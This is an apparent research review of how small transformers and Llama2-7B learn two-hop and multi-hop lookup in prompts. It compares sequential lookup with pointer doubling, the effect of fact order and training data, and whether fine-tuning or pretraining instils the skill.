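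One hop per layer is therefore the best that a small masked model can do on that task. However, the theorem is about very long prompts. For two layers, it covers only models in which the number of heads, their dimension and the bits of precision multiply to at most n^(1/256), which is about 1.06 for a prompt of a million tokens. It also doesn't apply to the prompts about fathers and sons, where the question names only the source and the facts alone determine every link.

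### Doubling in trained models

Transformers can learn pointer doubling through training. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on a mixture of tasks requiring 0 to 16 hops. Each prompt has a total length of 100 and consists of the number of hops followed by a random sequence drawn from four symbols. The model must give the answer for every position in the sequence.

The number of hops a model could learn roughly doubled with each added layer. A three-layer model kept the error below 1% for one and two hops, a four-layer model handled up to four hops, a five-layer model up to eight, and a six-layer model all sixteen. A six-layer model that made one hop per layer would have handled at most five.

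Sanford and colleagues warn that some of this success may have other causes. Their vectors have more entries than the prompt has tokens, which makes it easier for a model to memorise parts of the prompt. With only four symbols, a model can also often infer an answer without following the chain. Their four-layer model still gets 39% of the answers right at 16 hops, compared with 25% for choosing a symbol at random.

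The attention maps are more specific. For one 16-hop prompt, the table shows how many hops separate a position from the one it attends to. The trained model's column shows one of the four heads in each layer.

| Layer | Sequential lookup | Pointer doubling | Trained six-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 8 | 8 |

The trained model differs from the construction only in layer 5. Sanford and colleagues also compared every head with the attention patterns for different numbers of hops, averaging over ten prompts. In a four-layer model working on four hops, heads in layers 2 and 3 both attend one hop away, and layer 4 attends two hops away. Layer 3 distinguishes this circuit from sequential lookup because it attends again to the position one hop away, which has already found its own next link. In sequential lookup,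 layer 3 would attend two hops away, to the end of the second link.

This evidence is correlational, like the attention maps of Guo and colleagues, but it suggests that their result may not generalize. They write that their model is "prone to learn the sequential query mechanism", which may be true only in their training setup. Sanford and colleagues' models could not have reached eight hops, let alone sixteen, by sequential lookup. Those models also had to answer at every position, so training directly rewarded the intermediate positions for finding links that later positions could reuse, whereas the two-hop transformer is trained only on its final answer.

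### The order of the facts

In Sanford and colleagues' task, every hop leads back to an earlier point in the text, so the second-hop fact, "Ben Carl", comes before the first-hop fact, "Adam Ben". When the model reads that Ben is Adam's son, it has already seen that Carl is Ben's son. The position of "Ben" in "Adam Ben" can fetch "Carl", and the question symbol can then take "Carl" from there. Guo and colleagues always put "Adam Ben" before "Ben Carl", so in their version of doubling, information flows the other way, and the position of "Carl" fetches "Adam".

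Causal masking allows only one of these versions in each order, whereas sequential lookup works in both because the question comes last.

| Order of the facts | Sequential lookup | Carl's position fetches "Adam" | Ben's position fetches "Carl" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Ben … Ben Carl | possible | possible | blocked |
| Ben Carl … Adam Ben | possible | blocked | possible |

One could therefore test which circuit Guo and colleagues' trained transformer uses by swapping the two facts of the target chain and checking whether the model still answers "Carl". The prompt would still have 22 symbols, with parents and children alternating, so the first layer could copy parents from the usual positions. Sequential lookup would still reach Carl. With doubling, no earlier fact would be available to supply "Adam" to Carl's position, so the question symbol would have no match, and accuracy with five chains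 should fall to about 20% or less. Swapping the facts of a distractor chain instead, as a comparison, should make little difference to either circuit.

A correct answer would be stronger evidence than a wrong one, because a model that uses sequential lookup might still fail if its second layer has learned to expect bridges early in the prompt. The test also requires a model that has seen only one order in training, since a model trained on both orders could have learned both versions of doubling.

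### How starting values decide between circuits

If several circuits solve a task equally well, the random starting weights may determine which one develops. Muşat's experiments suggest this for longer chains. He trained three transformers, each with 12 layers and one head per layer, on three-hop chains with the last hop stated first. All three used more than the minimum of three heads. Each used one head to link the two symbols of a fact and three more to follow the chain, but the rest of the circuit differed greatly between them.

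Musat and colleagues studied such competition in terms of the elementary comparisons an attention head can make. For a class of tasks that includes k-hop induction, they prove that if a network's attention and output weights start as a combination of these comparisons and the corresponding ways of reading out an answer, they remain such a combination throughout training. With one head per layer, the combination has 28 coefficients for two layers and 1,428 for five, whereas their five-layer model has about 32 million weights.

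Like the proof that training moves a one-hop network in only 19 directions, this proof relies on a symmetry in the data, in which relabelling the symbols or shifting the positions of the facts gives equally likely prompts. It assumes perpendicular embeddings, fixed value weights, and gradients averaged over all possible prompts. It doesn't show that a network that starts elsewhere will move towards these coordinates, although the networks in the experiments do.

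Musat and colleagues then let three circuits compete on a one-hop task. In a three-layer network with one head per layer, an induction head can occupy layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. They trained several thousand networks, restricted to the seven coordinates that make up these circuits. In each network, they gave random starting strengths to the layer 2 search through the copies made in layer 1 and the layer 3 search through the copies made in layer 2, and set everything else to zero. After training, they kept one circuit at a time to see which gave the lowest loss.

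The starting strengths determined which circuit training found, but training didn't simply favour the circuit that began strongest. The circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefited from a strong search in layer 2, which it doesn't use. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 needed both searches to start strong, although it uses only one of them. Musat and colleagues suggest that the other search strengthens the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which then holds back the one in layers 1 and 3. Their training curves for 12 random seeds seem to support this.

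These networks solve only one hop, so they don't show that chance decides between sequential lookup and doubling. Guo and colleagues report consistent results across seeds. Their task may favour sequential lookup, but ordinary random weights also start every circuit at about the same low strength, so a handful of seeds would sample only a small part of the range that Musat and colleagues covered.

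### A two-hop model that learned doubling

Musat and colleagues also trained two five-layer models on two hops and extracted their circuits automatically. The extraction algorithm expresses the trained weights in the coordinates, then repeatedly removes the coordinate whose removal raises the loss least. It stops when any further removal would raise the loss above a set limit.

| What remains of the model | Circuit in layers 1, 3 and 4 | Circuit in layers 1, 2 and 3 |
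|---|---|---|
| The whole trained model | 93.8% correct | 90.6% correct |
| All coordinates the algorithm keeps | 92.2% (7 coordinates) | 84.4% (5 coordinates) |
| The four essential coordinates | 59.4% | 71.9% |

The remaining coordinates help the heads ignore irrelevant tokens. Without them, accuracy falls by 12 to 33 points, although Musat and colleagues describe them as marginal improvements.

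The paper doesn't say whether the models use sequential lookup or doubling, but the coordinates show that both use doubling. The training prompts state the second-hop fact first, as in "Ben Carl … Adam Ben … Adam". In the model that uses layers 1, 2 and 3, the first layer copies each parent's symbol to its child's position. In the second layer, each position attends to the position whose copied parent matches its own symbol, so Ben's position as Adam's son attends to Carl and copies "Carl". In the third layer, the question symbol "Adam" is matched in the same way to Ben's position, and the "Carl" stored there is copied to the question position. The output step therefore reads a symbol that two heads have copied in succession. In sequential lookup, the third layer would search for a copied "Ben", and the output step would read the identity of the last position attended to.

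The other model differs only in how layer 4 finds Ben again. It uses his position in the text instead of the copied "Adam", and still takes "Carl" from there.

Five layers leave ample room for sequential lookup, so lack of depth can't explain this choice, but the order of the facts might. An attention head applies the same weights at every position, so a head that has learned to take the question symbol from Adam to Ben will also take Ben to Carl, provided that "Ben Carl" comes before "Adam Ben". Learning the first hop then also produces half of the doubling circuit. In the order that Guo and colleagues use, Ben's position can't attend to Carl, and the only possible form of doubling requires a different kind of search from Carl's position.

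The two experiments also differ in other ways. Musat and colleagues sometimes made the bridge the target during training, which directly rewards the first hop, and they used a simplified network without multilayer perceptrons. To isolate the effect of order, one could train the three-layer transformer of Guo and colleagues three times, changing only the order of the facts: first-hop fact first, second-hop fact first, and both orders mixed. If order determines the circuit, the model should learn sequential lookup in the first case and doubling in the second. Mixed orders should favour sequential lookup, because it is the only one of the three circuits that can handle both orders.

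## Training experiments with longer chains and other distractors

Guo and colleagues trained their three-layer transformer on prompts in which every chain had two hops, the distractor chains shared nothing with the target chain, and each chain was equally likely to be the right one. In experiments that changed these conditions, models also learned to follow chains, but none is known to have first guessed evenly among the end entities, and some worked out the answer while reading the facts, before reaching the question.

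### Programs with chains of assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer to give the value of a variable at the end of a short program. A shortened example, which would have one statement per line, is:

> b = 8; q = b; c = 3; d = c; e = b; z = q; #z:

The last statement queries z. Since z refers to q, q refers to b, and b equals 8, the answer is 8 and takes three hops to reach. Querying q instead would take two hops, with b as the bridge and 8 as the end entity. The full programs have 17 lines (16 assignments and a query), and the queried chains are split equally among one, two, three and four hops.

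The remaining lines are distractors. The chain of c and d is separate from the target chain, while e branches off it at b. Because e also equals 8, a model that confused e with z would still answer correctly. Only chains that start from a different number can lead it to a wrong answer. In CRiT-QA, by contrast, every branch ended in a wrong answer.

The transformer has 12 layers with eight heads each and 37.8 million parameters. It trained for about 105,000 steps on 450,000 programs and learned to predict every token, not only the answer. Wu and colleagues divide its training into three phases, which they also found with five other random seeds.

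| Phase | Training steps | Accuracy | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–800 | about 12% | answers with a digit |
| 2 | 1,200–14,000 | 56% | favours the numbers on the first two lines |
| 3 | 34,000–105,400 | 99%, later above 99.9% | follows the chains |

In the first phase, the model guesses more crudely than Guo and colleagues' transformer. Its accuracy is 12%, close to the 10% it would get by naming one of the ten digits at random. A typical program has about five or six lines that assign a number, so choosing at random among those numbers would score somewhat more than 25%, including the times when a wrong line happens to contain the right digit. The model has therefore learned that the answer is a digit but makes little use of which numbers the program contains. Accuracy then jumps to 56%, and Wu and colleagues report no plateau in between.

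### Why the first line was a good guess

The early-line rule worked because of how Wu and colleagues generated the programs. The first line always assigns a number, because no earlier variable exists. Each later line assigns a number with a probability of 30% and otherwise refers to an earlier variable. When several chains could grow, the generator picks one with a probability proportional to the cube of its length, so a chain of three assignments is 27 times as likely to grow as a chain of one. A chain that starts on the first line can begin growing earlier, and the cubic weighting increases this advantage. The generator picks the queried variable with the same weighting.

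During the second phase, the model was right on more than 90% of the programs with the answer on line 1 and about 65% of those with the answer on line 2. If it was right on about 10% of the rest, line 1 must have held the answer in roughly half of all programs. Longer chains were also easier than short ones at this stage, because the number at the root of a long chain tends to be near the top, whereas the answer to a one-hop question can be on any line.

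Wu and colleagues had introduced the cubic weighting to block a different shortcut. In early experiments with simpler sampling, models could find the answer by picking the longest chain. The weighting produces programs with several long chains, which makes that shortcut unreliable, but it also concentrates the answers near the top of the program.

### The value moves forward through the program

To trace the final circuit, Wu and colleagues used activation patching. They changed the number at the root of the queried chain, for example from 8 to 5, patched in vectors from the altered program one position and layer at a time, and checked whether the answer changed to 5.

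When the answer was not on one of the first lines, the positions that mattered lay along the queried chain. In the example, the value starts at the "8" in "b = 8", moves to the "b" in "q = b", then to the "q" in "z = q", and finally to the query. Patching individual heads showed that heads in layers 6 and 7 carry the value across the first link, and heads in layers 7 to 9 carry it across the next two. By layer 10 it has reached the variable in the query, and three heads in layer 11 move it to the colon, where the model gives its answer. One head in layer 8 carries the value across both the second and third links, so the model does not have a separate head for each hop.

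This circuit depends on the order of the statements. When the model reads "q = b", it has already read "b = 8", so it can fetch the 8 and store it there. When it reads "z = q", it can fetch the 8 from the previous link. The query then needs only one lookup, because the value of z is already stored, whereas in Guo and colleagues' transformer both lookups happen at the question symbol.

With two hops, this is the same computation as the form of pointer doubling in which the bridge's position fetches the end entity. The two differ in longer chains, because doubling would let the value skip links, while the heads Wu and colleagues identified seem to move it about one link per layer.

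That description probably does not cover everything the model does. In four-hop programs, the patching signal disappears after the second position in the chain. Several positions may hold the value by then, so replacing it at one of them no longer changes the answer. The model also stayed accurate on chains of up to 13 hops when the answer was not near the top, although it was trained on chains of at most four. Four layers that each move the value by one link could not cover 13. The model may join links in larger steps, or these programs may be easier than they look, because a chain of 13 would leave only three lines for distractors if they also had 16 assignments.

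Wu and colleagues also found that the model stores values and names in separate sets of directions in the residual stream. At the "b" in "q = b", for example, it stores both the value and the name "q", copied from the left of the equals sign. When they swapped the contents of each set between programs, the answer changed as expected in 92% of cases for values and 87% for names. This is better evidence for buffer space than the low cosine similarities in Guo and colleagues' model, because it shows that later layers use the stored information.

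### The early-line rule survives

The model kept its rule for the first line after it had learned to follow chains. When the first line holds the answer to a question of two or more hops, the first layer copies the number directly to the colon at the end of the program. At the end of training, replacing the vector at the colon before the second layer still changed the answer more than 80% of the time. If the chain-following heads had also delivered the right value in these programs, they should have corrected the replacement, but apparently they rarely did. This suggests that the number on the first line is a default that the later layers override when the queried chain starts elsewhere. The rule for the second line mattered only early in training.

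This default is hard to see on ordinary test programs, where the model's accuracy is above 99.9%, but it shows up on programs of other lengths. Wu and colleagues tested the model on programs of 2 to 25 lines. It remained accurate when the answer was on the second line or later. When the answer was on the first line, accuracy dropped sharply for programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines. Accuracy on first-line answers also fell faster as the number of hops grew.

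This is probably because a program contributes almost nothing to the gradient once the early-line rule answers it correctly, so the heads that follow chains learn mainly from programs in which the rule fails. Musat and colleagues proved a similar effect for a one-hop task, where answering from memory weakens the training signal for the induction head.

### Counting positions and matching letters

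In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) compared two tasks that have the same chain structure but need different kinds of lookup. The examples below are shortened.

| | Number task | Letter task |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | K R M 2 3 1 | a4 b7 c2 da eb fd |
| Rule for a hop | step back by the given number of places | find the pair that begins with this pair's second letter |
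| Path from the last token | 1, 3, R | fd, da, a4 |
| Answer | R | a4 |

The real prompts have 17 tokens: eight possible answers, eight tokens that direct the hops, and the query. Each letter pair is a single token, so the model can search without first copying one letter to the other's position, and a hop takes one layer. One to four hops are equally common, and Urrutia and colleagues balanced the position of the answer so that favoring early or late positions would not help. For each task, they trained a 12-layer transformer with one head per layer.

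They classify a head by how its attention changes when two earlier tokens swap positions. A positional head keeps attending to the same positions, while a symbolic head follows the tokens. Guo and colleagues' lookup circuit needs a positional head to copy each parent to its child and two symbolic heads to match names.

In the number task, the answer is copied forward, as in Wu and colleagues' programs. The "3" in the example points to "R" and copies it in an early layer. The "1" points to the position of the "3" and copies the "R" only after it reaches that position. In the letter task, according to Urrutia and colleagues' simplified description, every pair copies the pair it points to. The last position therefore holds "fd", then "da" and then "a4", which is a sequential lookup. They derived both descriptions from attention patterns on correctly solved prompts and note that trained models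 sometimes make more than one hop in a layer.

The model trained on the number task became accurate first on one-hop prompts, then on two, three and four hops, while the model trained on the letter task improved on all four at nearly the same time. Urrutia and colleagues explain the difference by the order in which heads became clearly positional or symbolic. In the number task, each additional hop needs another positional head, and these heads developed one after another. The symbolic heads that preserve a finished answer through the remaining layers were ready early, so each new positional head could improve accuracy immediately. In the letter task, the last head to develop was in the final layer. Every answer passes through that layer, regardless of the number of hops, so what the earlier heads had learned could not improve accuracy until the last head was in place.

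This explanation fits the timing, but it rests on one trained model per task and no interventions. A direct test would make the final layer's head attend only to its own position from the first training step. If that head held back learning on the letter task, accuracy should rise one hop count at a time there too.

### Longer prompts

Urrutia and colleagues next made the prompts longer by adding tokens before the part that contains the answer, without changing the path to the answer. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy on prompts of up to 850 tokens, while the number model could handle almost no extra length.

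Both models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions, so that attention scores can depend on distance. Urrutia and colleagues analysed a simplified head with a single rotation angle θ and calculated an upper limit on the gap between its highest score and the next highest. For a prompt of n tokens, the limit is at most

number task: 2π²/n²

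letter task: 1 − cos(2π/8 − nθ).

The 8 is the number of letters in the vocabulary. A smaller gap makes it harder for the head to pick out the right token. For θ = 0.0027, the average angle in one layer of the letter model, going from 17 to 100 tokens lowers the limit from 0.26 to 0.13. In the number task, the limit falls from 0.07 to 0.002 because a rotation eventually returns close to its starting point, so distant positions start to resemble the right one.

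The analysis predicts which model performs better on long prompts, but not how long the prompts can be. At θ = 0.0027, the limit for the letter task reaches zero at about 290 tokens, where the simplified head could no longer distinguish the right pair from a neighbour in the alphabet. The trained model was still accurate at nearly three times that length, presumably because its heads combine many rotation angles.

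Urrutia and colleagues also tested three commercial models on one-hop versions of the tasks, with reasoning switched off and only the answer allowed. The table shows accuracy on the number task, then on the letter task.

| Tokens before the query | GPT 5.4 | GPT 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 98%, 96% | 55%, 87% | 40%, 92% |
| 32 | 45%, 99% | 23%, 96% | 15%, 88% |
| 100 | 8%, 85% | 7%, 66% | 6%, 86% |
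| 300 | 6%, 40% | 4%, 50% | 5%, 80% |

The pattern matches that of the small models, but it may have a different cause. In the number task, a language model must count items that its tokenizer may have split or merged, which is difficult whatever position encoding it uses. Urrutia and colleagues also kept only models that scored at least 85% on the letter task with 16 tokens, but set no similar requirement for the number task. These prompts take one hop, so they don't test whether the models can combine lookups. The results do suggest that matching names is easier than counting places when a model reads facts from a long prompt.

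### Depo, a task without end entities

Allen-Zhu designed a task called Depo for an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, to measure how many hops different architectures can learn to make without writing out steps. Each prompt describes a circle of names by listing the link from each name to the next, in random order, followed by up to ten questions of the form "which name comes k steps after this one?" Training covers every k from 1 to a maximum of 4, 8 or 16, and only the answers count towards the loss.

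The circle removes the shortcut that Guo and colleagues' transformer learned first. Every name is a parent once and a child once, so there are no end entities to pick out. All the links belong to one long chain, with no separate distractor chains, and a model goes wrong by losing its place in the chain or stopping at the wrong name. The smallest circle in the main test with short names has 225 names, so a random guess would be right less than once in 200 attempts.

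Allen-Zhu trained models with 8 or 12 layers and vectors of 512 or 768 entries. One version of the task uses up to 375 names of one or two tokens each, and up to 8 hops. The other uses up to 125 names of five to seven tokens each, and up to 16 hops. The table shows the results for three architectures with and without Canon layers, which mix neighbouring tokens.

| Architecture | Without Canon layers | With Canon layers |
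|---|---|---|
| Transformer with rotary encoding | 4 hops, if training stops at 4 | over 50% at 8 hops with short names, high accuracy at 16 hops with long names |
| Transformer without position encoding | essentially no success | as good or slightly better |
| Gated linear attention | 1 hop | 4 hops |

When training included questions of up to 8 hops, the transformer with rotary encoding and no Canon layers scored close to zero even on 4-hop questions. Two other linear models, Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet, also got no further than about 4 hops with Canon layers. Allen-Zhu traces the linear models' weakness to errors in storing and retrieving the links, even though their memory is large enough to hold the whole prompt many times over. These models struggled to reach 99% accuracy on one or two hops, and such errors add up over a longer path.

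A score near zero in this test means that a model learned too slowly, not that it could never learn the task. All models had the same number of training steps, and Allen-Zhu expects that an ordinary transformer with unlimited training could match one with Canon layers.

Models learned Depo in order, first one hop, then two, then three. In some runs, Canon layers did not change how fast the model learned one hop but greatly sped up the rest. They can take over the copying of a parent to its child, but this saves at most one attention layer, too little to explain why models with Canon layers handle two to four times as many hops. Allen-Zhu proposes that they help the training signal for a harder question reach earlier tokens and lower layers. A layer that serves one-hop questions well may discard information that two hops need, so it has to keep changing while the later layers learn. In support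 of this, he found that Canon layers in the first block alone gave only a small part of the benefit.

A model with at most 12 layers can't achieve the 16-hop result by making 16 lookups one after another at the question, so it must join some links in advance or cover several at a time. Allen-Zhu mentions preliminary probing in which models processed the circle before the first question, but did not publish the details.

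A smaller version would be easier to analyze. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) uses circles of ten names, one to four hops and a four-layer transformer. Using one layer to copy parents and one for each of four hops would take five layers, so a model that mastered four hops would have to manage with one fewer. The first question in each prompt would be the cleanest test, because a model can use the answers to earlier questions as shortcuts for later ones.

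### What models learn before they follow links

The stage that comes before reliable lookup differs from task to task, and in most cases the training data explain why.

| Training task | What pays off early | Intermediate stage |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate two-hop chains (Guo and colleagues) | recognising end entities | an even guess among five, 20% correct |
| Programs (Wu and colleagues) | the answer is often on the first line | a preference for early lines, 56% correct |
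| Number task (Urrutia and colleagues) | a quarter of the prompts need only one hop | short chains right, longer ones wrong |
| Letter task (Urrutia and colleagues) | the same, but the final layer develops late | no separate stage for each hop count |
| Depo (Allen-Zhu) | some questions need only one hop | one more hop at a time |

If only the question tells the candidates apart, a model that knows the candidates but doesn't yet use the question can do no better than guess evenly among them. Guo and colleagues' prompts meet this condition because they ask about a randomly chosen chain. If 70% of the prompts instead asked about the chain that begins first, a model could score 70% by always naming the end of that chain. Giving that answer a probability of 70% and dividing the rest evenly among the other candidates would lower the loss to 1.03, compared with 1.61 for an even guess. The loss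 would then probably plateau near 1.03, and the model would prefer a position, much like the one that Wu and colleagues trained.

Easier questions in the training data can also help, since a model can learn one hop first and then build on it. Muşat found that his transformers learned longer chains only when the training data contained an implicit curriculum of such questions, and that their attention heads then always emerged in the same order. Guo and colleagues' transformer learned two hops without one-hop questions, so a curriculum is not necessary for two hops in a small vocabulary.

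A positional rule is easy to mistake for an even guess when the test prompts are balanced. If Wu and colleagues' model, during the second phase of its training, were given programs with two separate chains, each the right one half of the time, it would confidently answer with the number on the first line and score about 50%. Its average probability would be the same for right and wrong answers, as Llama2-7B's is on the kinship prompts. Ordinary text is unlikely to be as balanced as Guo and colleagues' training data, so a pretrained model could have learned a preference of this kind.

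## What fine-tuning and pretraining data teach

A small amount of fine-tuning stops Llama2-7B from guessing. After Guo and colleagues fine-tuned it on prompts with a single distractor chain, it chose the correct end entity even among four distractors. Allen-Zhu argues, from different experiments, that a skill missing at the end of pretraining is hard to add afterwards. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, partly because neither study tested the other's exact claim.

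### From one distractor to four

The fine-tuning set contains 1,000 prompts, each with the target chain and one distractor chain. Training runs for 1,000 steps of four prompts each, so the model goes through 4,000 prompts in total and repeats each one about four times. The small transformer had trained on about 410,000 prompts by the time it stopped guessing, roughly a hundred times as many. But it started from random weights and had to learn everything from those prompts.

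Guo and colleagues used the small model to make a prediction before running the test. Llama2-7B's outputs resemble those of the small transformer just before its abrupt transition, so a little training on the task should make the large model use sequential lookup too. The sequential lookup circuit compares names and ignores chains whose names don't match, however many there are. A model fine-tuned with one distractor should therefore also handle several.

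Before fine-tuning, the model guesses when the prompt contains even one distractor. After fine-tuning, it assigns a high probability to the correct end entity with up to five chains. The paper plots these results without giving exact values.

Some of the increase may come from learning the format. Every fine-tuning prompt continues with a name, so the model can stop giving probability to words such as "the". But that would raise the probabilities of Carl and Frank equally, and it can't explain why the right answer stays much more probable than the wrong ones when there are four of them.

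The second part of the prediction was that the change would be abrupt. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning can't test this. Measuring the two probabilities every ten steps would show whether Llama2-7B plateaus and then suddenly improves, or improves gradually from the start.

### Rules that work only for two chains

The model could have failed the test, because some rules solve the fine-tuning prompts perfectly but break down when a prompt contains more chains. The table gives the expected accuracy of several strategies, assuming that each chain's first fact precedes its second and that all such orders are equally likely.

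| Strategy | 2 chains | 3 chains | 4 chains | 5 chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess evenly among the end entities | 50% | 33% | 25% | 20% |
| Find Adam's fact and take the next end entity after it | 67% | 51% | 42% | 36% |
| Rule out one wrong end entity and guess among the rest | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| Follow the chain if it lies within the first four facts, otherwise guess | 100% | 60% | 41% | 31% |
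| Follow the links wherever they are | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The third and fourth strategies would always have given the right answer on the two-chain prompts used for fine-tuning, because ruling out Frank leaves only Carl and the first four facts are the whole prompt. With five chains, both facts of the target chain fall within the first four only 13% of the time. A consistently high probability for the right answer at five chains rules out both strategies.

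The second strategy uses the question to find Adam and beats an even guess for every number of chains, but it never connects one "Ben" with the other. It works only because the second fact of a chain tends to follow the first fairly closely. A score somewhat above chance therefore doesn't show that a model can make two hops, even when its answer clearly depends on the question.

Sequential lookup would produce the results in the last row, but so would pointer doubling, or a circuit that worked out every end entity's grandfather and then lowered the scores of those that didn't match. Llama2-7B has 32 layers, enough for any of these. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches the model "a correct mechanism", which the results support if it means some way of following links. The results don't show that this mechanism is sequential lookup, and Guo and colleagues don't report examining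 the fine-tuned model's attention heads.

### Other wordings, orders and numbers of hops

The paper describes one set of six templates and mentions none held back for testing. The names also come from the same lists of twenty, but memorising prompts would help little because names can fill a two-chain kinship template in about 28 million ways. Familiar wording cannot explain how the model chooses between Carl and Frank, because their chains have the same wording, but it could limit how far the skill extends. One could check this by fine-tuning on five templates and testing on the sixth, or by ending a kinship prompt with "Therefore, Adam is the father of". A model that had learned to follow the links in general would answer "Ben", while one that had learned to jump from any name to the end of its chain would still answer "Carl".

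Every prompt in Guo and colleagues' training and test data also states a chain's first fact before its second. *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (2025) suggests that this order matters. It tested language models on questions that require several retrieved documents, and varied the documents' order. Fine-tuned models with causal masking did best when the order matched the chain of reasoning, so Guo and colleagues' model may do worse when the facts come in another order.

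Swapping the two facts of the target chain would measure how much Llama2-7B depends on their order, but it would identify the circuit less clearly than in the small transformer, which was trained on only one order. Llama2-7B's pretraining data mentions people and places in every order, so the model could have learned both forms of pointer doubling. If it still answered "Carl" after the swap, sequential lookup would be only one possible explanation.

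Guo and colleagues call their result length generalization, but the prompts grow from four facts to ten only by adding distractors, and the answer still takes two lookups. If the prompt added "Carl is the father of Greg" and asked for Adam's great-grandson, a sequential circuit would need another head, in a later layer, to search for "Carl", and nothing in the fine-tuning data rewards learning that extra step.

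Evidence on longer chains is mixed. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on programs of up to four hops, and it stayed accurate on chains of up to 13 as long as the answer was not near the top of the program. But *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) examines a sharp drop in large language models' performance when a problem takes more steps than their training examples did, even though the method stays the same and the models write out their steps. The errors are concentrated at a few types of token position. A model's success with five chains is therefore poor evidence of whether it can follow a third hop.

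### The case for teaching it early

Allen-Zhu bases his argument on two earlier sets of experiments he ran with colleagues. In the first, a model learned to solve school mathematics problems from solutions that contained no mistakes, and therefore no corrections. The researchers then tried to teach it error correction with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. This failed. Training all the weights also failed unless it lasted about as long as pretraining had, and Allen-Zhu counts that as more pretraining. He says LoRA failed because a really different skill requires too large a change.

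In the second set, models could flexibly recall facts stored in their weights but had trouble classifying or comparing them without first writing them down. He expects that teaching these operations would again take something close to continued pretraining. He also cites studies of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This training mostly makes a model better at using the reasoning abilities it already has, though very long training can extend them.

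None of this evidence concerns looking up two facts in a prompt. The second set of experiments may be a poor guide to that task, because Allen-Zhu describes reasoning about stored knowledge as harder than reasoning about text in the prompt. The failures in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* may also be a poor guide, because they too involve facts stored in a model's weights.

Allen-Zhu tested his own models before any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or special training in reasoning, so that differences in later training would not affect the comparison between architectures. He does not report trying to fine-tune them on the two-hop questions, so his claim that two-hop lookup in particular would be hard to add later is an extrapolation. The success of Llama2-7B counts against a strict reading of that claim, but it is consistent with his wording, since he calls adding the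 skill late costly, though not impossible.

He advises mixing examples of reasoning over a prompt into the pretraining data from early on. Simple two-hop questions should appear well before the trillionth token, while harder material such as competition mathematics can come later. The model could then organise its internal states for reasoning as it acquires knowledge, rather than having to reshape them afterwards.

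There is good evidence that the examples a model trains on matter. In Depo, the circle-of-names task, transformers with fewer than 100 million parameters learned to make several hops when their training consisted of such questions. Models up to eighty times as large, trained on a trillion tokens of web text, mostly failed at two hops. That text had been rewritten to restate facts in varied forms, which makes knowledge easier for a model to use later, so such variety is evidently not enough to teach two-hop lookup.

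The comparison does not test whether the examples must come early. The Depo models saw multi-hop questions throughout training, and no matching group saw them only at the end. A direct experiment would train three models on the same web text and the same number of two-hop examples, placing the examples at the beginning for one model, evenly throughout for another and at the end for the third. It would then test all three on wordings that none of them had seen. At 1.3 billion parameters, each run would take about 7,000 hours on an H200 graphics processor, based on Allen-Zhu's own figures. An 8-billion-parameter run takes about 40,000 hours and costs roughly $100,000.

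Early habits may get in the way of later learning, since Wu and colleagues' transformer kept its early-line rule even after it had learned to follow chains. If pretraining on web text similarly teaches a model to repeat recent names, examples seen late in training would have to overcome that preference. But 1,000 prompts after pretraining were enough to change Llama2-7B's answers on these templates.

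### How both could be right

The two studies may mean different things by learning the skill. For Guo and colleagues, the model succeeds if it follows chains in six templates it has practised, while Allen-Zhu wants a skill that a model can use in any text. A model could plausibly learn the narrow skill from 1,000 prompts but need broad training to learn the general one.

The birth-year questions would be a good test of the fine-tuned Llama2-7B, since they use other relations and state the second-hop facts first. If the model failed, one would need to change the relations and the order of the facts separately to find out why. For instance, it might follow links between birth years when the prompt gives the links first. The versions with 500 tokens of unrelated text should be tested last, because they add a difficulty that fine-tuning on short prompts does not address.

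The other possibility is that fine-tuning works quickly when most of a circuit is already in place and slowly when it isn't. In the three-number model of training, for example, raising all three strengths from 0 to 2 barely changes the loss but makes the gradient for the last stage about eleven times as large. Plain gradient descent then completes the circuit in fewer than 100 steps, instead of about 2,900.

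These step counts don't carry over to a language model with billions of weights, but they show that two models can guess equally badly and yet need very different amounts of further training to succeed. Llama2-7B might have needed only a little, while the mathematics model that had never seen a correction might have needed much more. If so, Allen-Zhu's warning would apply to skills for which pretraining has built almost nothing, and two-hop lookup would not be one of them, at least in Llama2-7B.

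Allen-Zhu's published transformers make it fairly easy to test whether a partly formed circuit is what makes fine-tuning fast, since only the largest ones clearly beat guessing on the two-hop questions. One could fine-tune models of each size on 1,000 birth-year prompts, with the same settings as for Llama2-7B, and count the steps each needs to answer reliably. If the circuit explanation is right, the largest models should need far fewer steps. If models of every size learned quickly and could also answer two-hop questions about cities and colleges, this skill would not need to be in the pretraining data. Quick success on birth years alone would fit the narrow-template explanation.

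### Strengthening a circuit or building one

Fine-tuning strengthens an existing circuit if the heads that perform the lookup afterwards were already doing so weakly. It builds a new one if those heads previously did something else, or nothing useful on these prompts. Llama2-7B's rapid learning suggests strengthening, but a model with good general-purpose parts, such as heads that copy names and match repeated words, might also form a new circuit quickly.

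Llama2-7B may have had part of the circuit before fine-tuning, even though it failed at the task. In the three-number model, strengths of 2 raise the probability of the right answer by less than two percentage points, so a partly formed circuit could easily go unnoticed in a plot. Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B slightly prefer the right answer, which may be a sign of such a circuit, but Guo and colleagues report fine-tuning results only for Llama2-7B.

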